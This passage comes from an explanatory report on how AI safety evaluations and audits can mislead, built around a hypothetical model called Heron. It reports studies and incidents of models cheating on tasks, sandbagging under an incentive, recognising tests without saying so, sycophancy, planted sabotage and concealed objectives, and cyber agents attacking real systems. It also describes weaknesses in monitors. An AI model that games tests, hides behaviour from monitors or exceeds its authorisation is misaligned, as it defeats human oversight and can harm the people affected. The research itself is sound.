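Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be false. Leaving the attempts out avoids that assumption but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and the time-horizon test contributed little to its conclusion that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but METR based it mainly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

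The problem extends beyond METR's tasks. In July 2026, AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable, so it errs on the side of caution when the claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Other faults can falsely reassure by hiding an ability. A model may refuse a task it could have done, or a missing file may make the task impossible. So that refusals would hide less, OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer cyber requests.

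Graders also make mistakes. On one set of difficult prompts about hate, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers 86.8% of the time, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Developers have more reason to investigate a disappointing score than one that is better than expected, although a grading error is equally possible in both cases.

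### Evaluation awareness

The GPT-5.5 card includes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for scheming in AI models. Apollo tested whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately perform badly, if a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. On the main task, the model had an incentive to score below 50%, but it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. In 52% of these samples, however, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. The figure was 0% without the incentive, which suggests that the model recognised the test because of the incentive.

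GPT-5.5 may have answered well because it has no tendency to sandbag, or because it recognised a test for sandbagging. The second explanation is hard to defend for the 48% of samples with weaker signs of evaluation awareness or none. The model got at least 99.2% of those right, even if all its wrong answers were among them. Evaluation awareness could explain that only if the model often recognised the test without mentioning it. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 does not readily sandbag under this sort of incentive, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it were sure that nobody was testing it.

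There is some evidence that models can be aware of something without saying so. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied a related ability, recognising who the user is. They gave Claude models the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 people. Some were prominent in AI, some were celebrities, and others had invented names or ordinary jobs. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity.

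On average, Claude treated prominent AI figures much like ordinary users. Its stated confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points, and it refused borderline requests about as often. The differences were larger for some individuals. Compared with the average for ordinary users, Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Yet Claude mentioned the user's identity in its visible reasoning in only 0.84% of trials, and the possibility of an evaluation in 1.5%.

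Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, but their behaviour still changed with the user. The study shows that a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it, and that tests with made-up names and companies may miss behaviour that depends on real ones. The researchers found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tried, and their results do not show that models hide dangerous behaviour from testers.

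A drop in how often models mention being tested is hard to interpret. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them but mentioned them less often. Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

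METR was reassured to find GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI's methods were detecting cheating and attempts to conceal it, they would probably also detect more serious misalignment. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. This argument treats the visible misbehaviour as a check that the detection methods work, but it is a good check only for flaws that a model makes little effort to hide. If a developer's next model appears to misbehave less, the developer needs separate evidence that training removed the bad behaviour and did not just make it less visible.

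Alarming results may not carry over either. Anthropic advises readers to ask whether a situation that produced bad behaviour in an audit could plausibly arise in deployment, and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit.

### Test prompts and real requests

Kaur tested how closely benchmark prompts resemble ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public archive of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity both by wording and by a neural network's representation of meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

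This is what one would expect if most people never ask a chatbot for anything harmful. The archive represents ordinary use, and Kaur points out that the benchmarks could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble what attackers send. She knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. Her comparison therefore shows that a clean result on AdvBench is little evidence of how a model behaves in everyday conversations, but it doesn't show how well the result predicts behavior under attack.

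OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of prompts can affect a result. On deliberately difficult prompts about harassment, the model gave unacceptable answers 17.8% of the time. On a sample resembling ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that only 0.056% of responses would break its harassment policy, before accounting for other safeguards. The first rate is more than 300 times the second. Neither is wrong, but it would be a serious mistake to take the first as the rate in normal use or the second as the rate under attack.

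Test writers may also fail to anticipate how people ask ordinary questions. AISI built a benchmark called RealityTest to find out whether AI systems admit to being AI. When people were unsure what they were talking to, only 31% asked directly, and their questions were far more varied than machine-generated ones. AISI found that the wording and context of the question affected honesty more than the choice of model did, across 17 text models and 6 speech models. A developer who tested Heron only with "Are you an AI?" might learn little about how it answers most people who want to know, even if it got a perfect score.

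### Updates and the GPT-4o case

The version outsiders test may differ from the one the public receives. After AISI found its jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other outside red-teaming campaigns. This is evidence that OpenAI had dealt with those attacks, but much weaker evidence that another six hours of expert work would have found no new ones.

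Models also change after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. One of them, in April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

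The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update on the strength of the favourable results. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

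The automated evaluations provided almost no evidence about whether the update was sycophantic, because a sycophantic model would have been about as likely to pass them as any other (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The update's success in the user trial may have been slight evidence that it was sycophantic, since a sycophantic model is more likely to do well in such a trial if people tend to like flattery. The testers' vague complaints correctly suggested a problem, but nobody could quantify them.

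OpenAI tested the same update it released, but wrongly assumed that tests adequate for earlier updates would be adequate for this one. Heron's hospital customers face a similar risk whenever the developer improves Heron's bedside manner and reports that the model still passes all the usual tests.

### Faulty test environments

Agents need a working environment, with files, tools and often a network. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that tests of agents depend on many pieces of software, which leaves plenty of room for bugs. The usual summary, the share of tasks a model solved, doesn't show whether it failed a task because it lacked the skill or because a tool crashed, but the transcripts can. Having people do the tasks also helps, since a task that a person has completed in the same environment is at least possible. METR has people do most of its tasks,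 mainly to measure how long they take.

In the summer of 2026, faulty test environments had consequences outside the tests. Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. Its security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems.

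Such episodes are difficult to use as evidence about deployment. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated might never attack one knowingly. But a user could also falsely tell the model that a target is simulated, and a model that ignores signs that its target is real would be dangerous no matter who used it. The episodes do show that evaluators can be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. A safety claim that depends on those conditions needs evidence that someone checked them, such as a record of the network traffic.

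### Forecasting, retesting and monitoring

Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing a new model on real conversations before they release it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. They then used other AI models to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of known kinds. After release, they repeated the counts on real traffic to check how accurate the forecasts from the earlier counts had been.

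The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual difficult prompts were right in 7 of 13, little better than chance. The method's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Signs of test awareness were about as rare with this method as in real use, and much rarer than in traditional evaluations.

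The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the results for GPT-5.4. On their main statistical measure, the forecasts were no better overall than this assumption, and they had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories. Many rates had barely changed between the two models, which favours a forecast of no change. Rates had changed by at least half in 11 categories, and the method had the smaller error in 8 of those. A developer would therefore gain most from the method when an update has changed how often a model misbehaves, which is also when the old test results are least trustworthy.

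The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses web search as if it were a calculator. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error arose because the simulation did not reproduce ChatGPT's working environment closely enough. The researchers estimate that with a perfect reproduction, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The same weakness is likely to matter more for agents, whose behaviour depends on what their tools return. For coding agents, OpenAI has built a simulator that imitates the tools' responses. When another model was given a real and a simulated record of a task, it identified the real one only 52.5% of the time.

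Outsiders can use a version of this method. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replaced OpenAI's private conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most typical of agents as for the rest. Only OpenAI could have checked these forecasts, because only it has the real rates. An outsider who uses WildChat to test another company's model has to assume that the method works equally well for that model.

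Samples of real traffic can still miss rare harms. If 100,000 conversations contain no failures, the rule of three means the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They still consider traditional stress tests necessary for rare and severe harms. Replayed conversations show what a model tends to do for typical users, but little about what a determined attacker could get from it.

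Retesting after each update addresses version changes more directly. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also concluded that no launch is "small". That April, before restoring the old model, OpenAI had first rewritten the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. A developer that retests only after retraining would miss such changes, which can alter a model's behaviour for every user.

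Monitoring after release can catch what earlier tests missed, if the harm is visible and the company can undo it. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday, and began a rollback on Monday that took about a day. Despite this quick response, many people used the flawed model in the meantime, and if a model were helping someone make a biological weapon, even an hour's delay could be too long.

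Developers can measure how often a monitor detects misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the monitor for its internal coding agents on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as seriously misaligned, running each one ten times, and the monitor gave a sufficiently high severity rating in 97.6% of runs. The researchers then removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a problem that nobody had foreseen. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases 2 or above on a scale from 0 to 4, but fewer than half 3 or above. OpenAI's staff mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed most of the unforeseen cases. The company says it is developing further stages to flag unusual cases with lower ratings for review.

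## What an independent audit adds

Most of the evidence about Heron so far comes from its developer, which chose the tests, ran them and wrote up the results. An outside auditor can look for flaws that the developer missed and check whether the developer's account of its work is true. How much an audit adds depends on the auditor's task, and "audit" can refer to at least three different tasks.

### Testing, confirming and judging

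Sometimes an independent audit consists only of testing the model, which is strictly speaking an evaluation. A favourable conclusion then means that the testers found no serious flaw with the access and time they had, and it has the same limits as any other clean result. Outside testers contribute a different method and usually have less reason than the developer to hope for a good score.

Sometimes an auditor confirms that the company's statements are true. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to do this. Assessors can rerun the developer's tests, review whether those tests measure the right thing, or follow the developer's reasoning from the results to its conclusion about safety. Rerunning a test can expose a coding error, or a score that changes when someone rewords the prompt slightly, but a badly designed test will produce the same misleading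 result again. Reviewing the design can catch that problem, but will miss faults that appear only when the test runs. A favourable conclusion means that the developer did what it said and, if the auditor also followed the reasoning, that the results support the developer's claims.

Finally, the auditor may judge the company's practices against a standard, such as a rule that the safety team must approve every release. A favourable conclusion means the company met the standard. This is evidence about Heron only to the extent that developers with flawed models find the standard harder to meet.

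An audit that confirms a company's statements adds the most information when the tests behind them were good. Suppose that one in ten developers whose model fails a check would report a pass anyway. Under the strict check, developers would then report a pass for 14.5% of flawed models instead of 5%, lowering the likelihood ratio of a reported pass from 19 to about 6.6. An auditor who rules out false reports restores the ratio to 19, which raises the probability that Heron is sound from 96.3% to 98.7%. Under the lenient check, the same audit raises the ratio only from 1.7 to 1.9, and the probability from 87.4% to 88.4%.

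### Levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries usually offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. An auditor who gives limited assurance does a modest amount of work and typically reports that nothing suggested the company's statement was wrong. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance gathers enough evidence to say that the statement is right in every important respect, though even this is not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues mention a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise less.

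For frontier AI developers, meaning those whose models are at or near the state of the art, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
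| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; safety cases; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to models and training data; the right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
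| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware and premises | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in trusted cryptography |

Auditors' methods change with the level. At AAL-1, they run their own tests, do some red-teaming and interview a few key staff, but they take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, look for sandbagging, and check that the model they examine is the one the public uses. At AAL-3, they watch major decisions as they happen and use automated monitoring to alert them to changes. At AAL-4, several teams with no shared dependencies would work separately, make unannounced visits, and take apart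 samples of computer hardware to look for tampering.

Most importantly, an auditor at either of the two lower levels may well notice a mistake by Heron's developer, but probably won't notice careful lying. An AAL-2 audit is therefore quite useful to a reader who worries mainly about honest mistakes, but it should offer little reassurance to someone who suspects the developer of hiding a dangerous model.

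Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice as of January 2026 at AAL-1, and cited METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first examples. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but gave early 2027 and late 2027 as optimistic dates for the two levels if serious investment began soon. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that audits at the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

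An AAL-3 auditor could report with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a high level does not imply a favourable conclusion. The levels rank audits by their time, access and methods, and nobody has measured how many flaws auditors find at each level. More access plausibly leads to more discoveries, but experiments with planted flaws suggest that the relationship is inconsistent.

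### Accurate audits that mislead

Suppose auditors examine Heron's public chatbot thoroughly and correctly conclude that it is well controlled. A reader may still misjudge the risk the developer poses. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen.

The public chatbot may not be representative of a developer's other systems. Developers also run research models, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product has. The riskiest version of Heron may be one that only the developer's staff can use. METR now proposes to study such systems, for example by analysing whether a company's internal agents could cause serious harm undetected.

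The developer may also change the configuration after the audit without retraining Heron, by giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter, or sending some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true.

Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. Heron might refuse every harmful request in a chat window, yet help with the same harm as part of an agent that works through a long series of innocent-looking steps. Engineers in other fields know this problem well. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, recall the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The manufacturer had updated the control software without adequate review of how it worked with the rest of the aircraft, and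 pilots had no training in countering its errors. Aviation has had dedicated audits of how parts fit together since the 1960s. For AI, Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system. They found 58 documents on auditing how AI systems fit together, and about two-thirds of those proposed a method instead of applying one. (The error can also run the other way, since strong controls may make a system safe even though the model inside it has alarming abilities.)

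The last problem is weak internal security. Heron's public interface may be well defended while the computers that store its weights are not. A thief who copied the weights could run Heron without the filters that the auditors examined. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, and there have probably been other, undisclosed cases.

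### How often auditors find planted flaws

Researchers can use positive controls to measure how well audits detect problems, as they can with red teams. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the hidden objective. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts through an API.

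Access probably helped the three teams that succeeded, but with only one team in the fourth team's position, nobody can separate the effect of access from skill or luck. Three successes are also too few to show that well-equipped teams are reliable. If such teams found the flaw only 37% of the time, three in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time.

Human auditors are scarce and cannot be reused once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that one of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. For AuditBench, a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an openly available model and trained them not to confess. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in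 policy discussions. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, finished each investigation with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. With the best additional tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest group had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

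The type of flaw mattered just as much. Using chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to users' mistakes in only 17. When the researchers also gave it transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in a wide range of scenarios, it identified the first flaw in 37 investigations and the second in 41. An audit's detection rate therefore depends on the flaw, and a developer's claim that its auditors catch 60% of planted flaws is hard to interpret without knowing which flaws were planted.

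Access to a model helps auditors only if they know how to use it. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well than the best tools for prompting it. One of them, which pushed the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they did not have. These results can be reconciled with the 2025 exercise, because none of the tools gave the agent the training data, which the successful teams in 2025 had. The agent also used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered a basic tool for making the model continue a piece of text, the agent never tried it.

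These figures give a rough idea of how much a clean audit should raise confidence in Heron. If auditors find 58% of flaws and never accuse a sound model, a clean audit has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.42, or about 2.4, and raises the probability that Heron is sound from 80% to about 90%. If they find 22.2%, the ratio is about 1.3 and the probability rises only to 84%. The assumption that auditors never accuse a sound model is generous. The AuditBench agent always made ten guesses, and it would have made ten about a sound model too, so someone would have to work out which were true. The planted flaws may also have been easier to find than flaws that arise by accident, because the researchers trained them in directly. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and a more capable auditor would probably find more.

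In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic carries out on its own models. The auditor was not an outsider, but outsiders could use the same methods. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two others without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, and the chance of doing that by tossing a coin is 1 in 32.

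The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, including open statements of intent to sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of results. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An outside auditor who receives only summary scores from a developer could therefore miss a flaw that the developer's own tests had recorded. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so the experiment is good evidence that this kind of audit catches open sabotage but little evidence about whether it catches concealed sabotage.

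### METR's review of a risk report

Some auditors examine a developer's argument instead of searching its model for flaws. In early 2026, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed it. Anthropic's main claim was that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic considered eight routes to such a catastrophe, including the model undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's computers. One of its four general arguments was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

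METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) took about three weeks. The reviewers received the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. For its earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) had also interviewed key employees. The reviewers drew on METR's own tests of Opus 4.6, but they do not list any repeats of Anthropic's experiments among their evidence.

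METR agreed with Anthropic's main claim. It also agreed that five of the eight routes contributed little risk, and mostly agreed about the other three. It accepted three of the four general arguments but was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, which suggested there might be more. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it did not look for cheating in exactly the same way both times.

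METR's other main objection concerned the evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic had relied chiefly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that, within three months, better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five had at first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought that following up on these worrying answers might have pressured the employees to change their minds, though they may also have misunderstood the question the first time.

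The review shows what access can add even when auditors run few tests. From private correspondence, METR learned that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, and that an automated search for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had people check the missed tasks, which largely settled METR's concern. In response to the review, Anthropic also improved the argument in its report, without changing the model, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

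METR's agreement deserves a little less weight than it might seem to. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so readers who have already considered that record would count it twice if they gave METR's agreement full weight. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, an arrangement METR hopes to end. But the review contains a lot of criticism. Its most useful part is the list of arguments METR found weak, which readers would miss if they learned only that METR "agreed".

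### Meeting a standard without answering the question

METR chose its own questions, but auditors who work to a standard depend on the people who wrote it. A study of DNA-analysis software shows that this can cause serious problems. American forensic laboratories use such software to judge whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample from a crime scene. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. These programs are less reliable for some samples, such as those with very little DNA or a mixture from several people. Before using a program in casework, a laboratory has to test it and establish which kinds of sample it works acceptably for.

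*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these tests as audits, although the laboratories carry them out themselves. It compares five published reports with ASB 018, an American standard for such tests. All five could reasonably claim to comply, but they fell short of the standard's goals, which were for laboratories to find out where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They also left out details that an outsider would need to check their conclusions.

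Jin and colleagues blame the standard's wording. It leaves important terms undefined and tells laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing. Some judges have rightly excluded results because a sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. In another case, the court treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the evidence. If laboratories can comply without finding out where the software fails, compliance gives a judge almost no reason to trust the result for a particular sample.

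The study doesn't show that the software ever gave wrong answers, and five reports are a small sample. But the same thing could easily happen with Heron. Suppose a standard requires developers to "consider the risk of misuse by novices". Heron's developer could comply by holding a meeting, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that it took place. A hospital that read the certificate would learn nothing about what Heron does when a novice asks it for help with a pathogen.

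### Legal requirements in late 2026

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies a role in verifying the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this approach and notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but not to commission an independent audit. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluation of the models that pose the greatest risks, with some exceptions. This is closer to requiring testing than to requiring an audit of the whole company.

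When Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment at the end of 2025, developers took part voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts, and could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published. Stronger requirements are under discussion. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans, and warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still very hard to build.

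## Whether an auditor would report bad news

Suppose Heron's auditors find a serious flaw. If the developer can influence what they publish, the public may never hear of it. How much a favourable report is worth therefore depends on two probabilities: d, that the auditor finds a flaw that is there, and r, that the auditor's report reveals a flaw it has found. A flawed system fails its audit only if the auditor both finds and reports the flaw, so it passes with probability

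1 − dr

Suppose that 95% of sound systems pass and that auditors find the flaw in 80% of flawed systems. If they report everything they find, 20% of flawed systems pass, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If they report only half of what they find, 60% of flawed systems pass, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. With that underreporting, a pass raises the probability that Heron is sound from 80% to 86%, instead of to 95%.

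| Flaws the auditor finds | Reports half | Reports 90% | Reports all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.75 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 9.5 | no limit |

Better access can raise d, but it cannot make up for suppressed reporting. An auditor who finds every flaw but reports only half of them provides a ratio of 1.9, no better than that of an auditor who finds half the flaws and reports them all.

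Suppression weakens an unfavourable report as evidence much less than it weakens a favourable one. If auditors suppress real findings and false alarms in equal proportion, r cancels out. With these figures, a flawed system is 16 times as likely as a sound one to get a bad report, whether auditors publish all their bad news or half of it. Suppressing half the false alarms would also let 97.5% of sound systems pass instead of 95%, which hardly changes the table. Someone who doubts an auditor's independence should therefore discount its praise much more than its criticism.

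### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has measured r for AI auditors, but economists have come close to measuring it for factory auditors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system.

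| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Independent re-measurement | One round near the end, without warning and with no effect on pay | A random 20% of readings throughout, on unannounced visits |

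Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates in the air. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

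Under the usual system, about 44% of the engineers' readings were over the limit, and the auditors must have passed at least 65% of those. These figures suggest, roughly, that the auditors were at most 1.5 times as likely to pass a reading within the limit as one over it. Under the new system, this likelihood ratio could have been as high as 7.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. An auditor's r depends on the terms of the job as well as the auditor's character, so there is reason to ask about the contract even when the auditor has a good reputation.

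Gujarat already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their licences for false reports. These rules did little to keep auditors honest while nobody checked their readings. An audit often sold for less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors probably never took them. In such cases d and r are hard to separate, because an auditor who does not intend to report a problem has no reason to look for one.

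Plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimated reduction is sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

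Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund, the re-measurements or the pay for accuracy. They suspect that some of the changes would fail alone. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, even if a fund pays the auditor. There is some evidence that pay for accuracy had its own effect, since reported pollution under the new system jumped just as that pay began.

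Auditors of AI companies would probably also report more truthfully if the company could not choose, pay or dismiss them and someone else checked their work, though the size of the effect may be very different. Gujarat had 42 audit firms competing on price in the first year, whereas few organisations can audit a frontier AI developer, and some of them are nonprofits that take no fee. These differences suggest a higher r than in Gujarat's usual system, but they also make random assignment harder.

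Repeating an auditor's measurements is even harder for an AI model. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but no instrument measures whether Heron would scheme against its developer. An overseer could instead repeat a sample of the auditor's tests, or give the auditor a model with a planted flaw and check whether the auditor reports it. Finally, the plants cut their pollution because the regulator fined them or disconnected their electricity, whereas an AI developer that invited its auditors voluntarily may face only embarrassment if they report problems.

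### The proposal to embed evaluators

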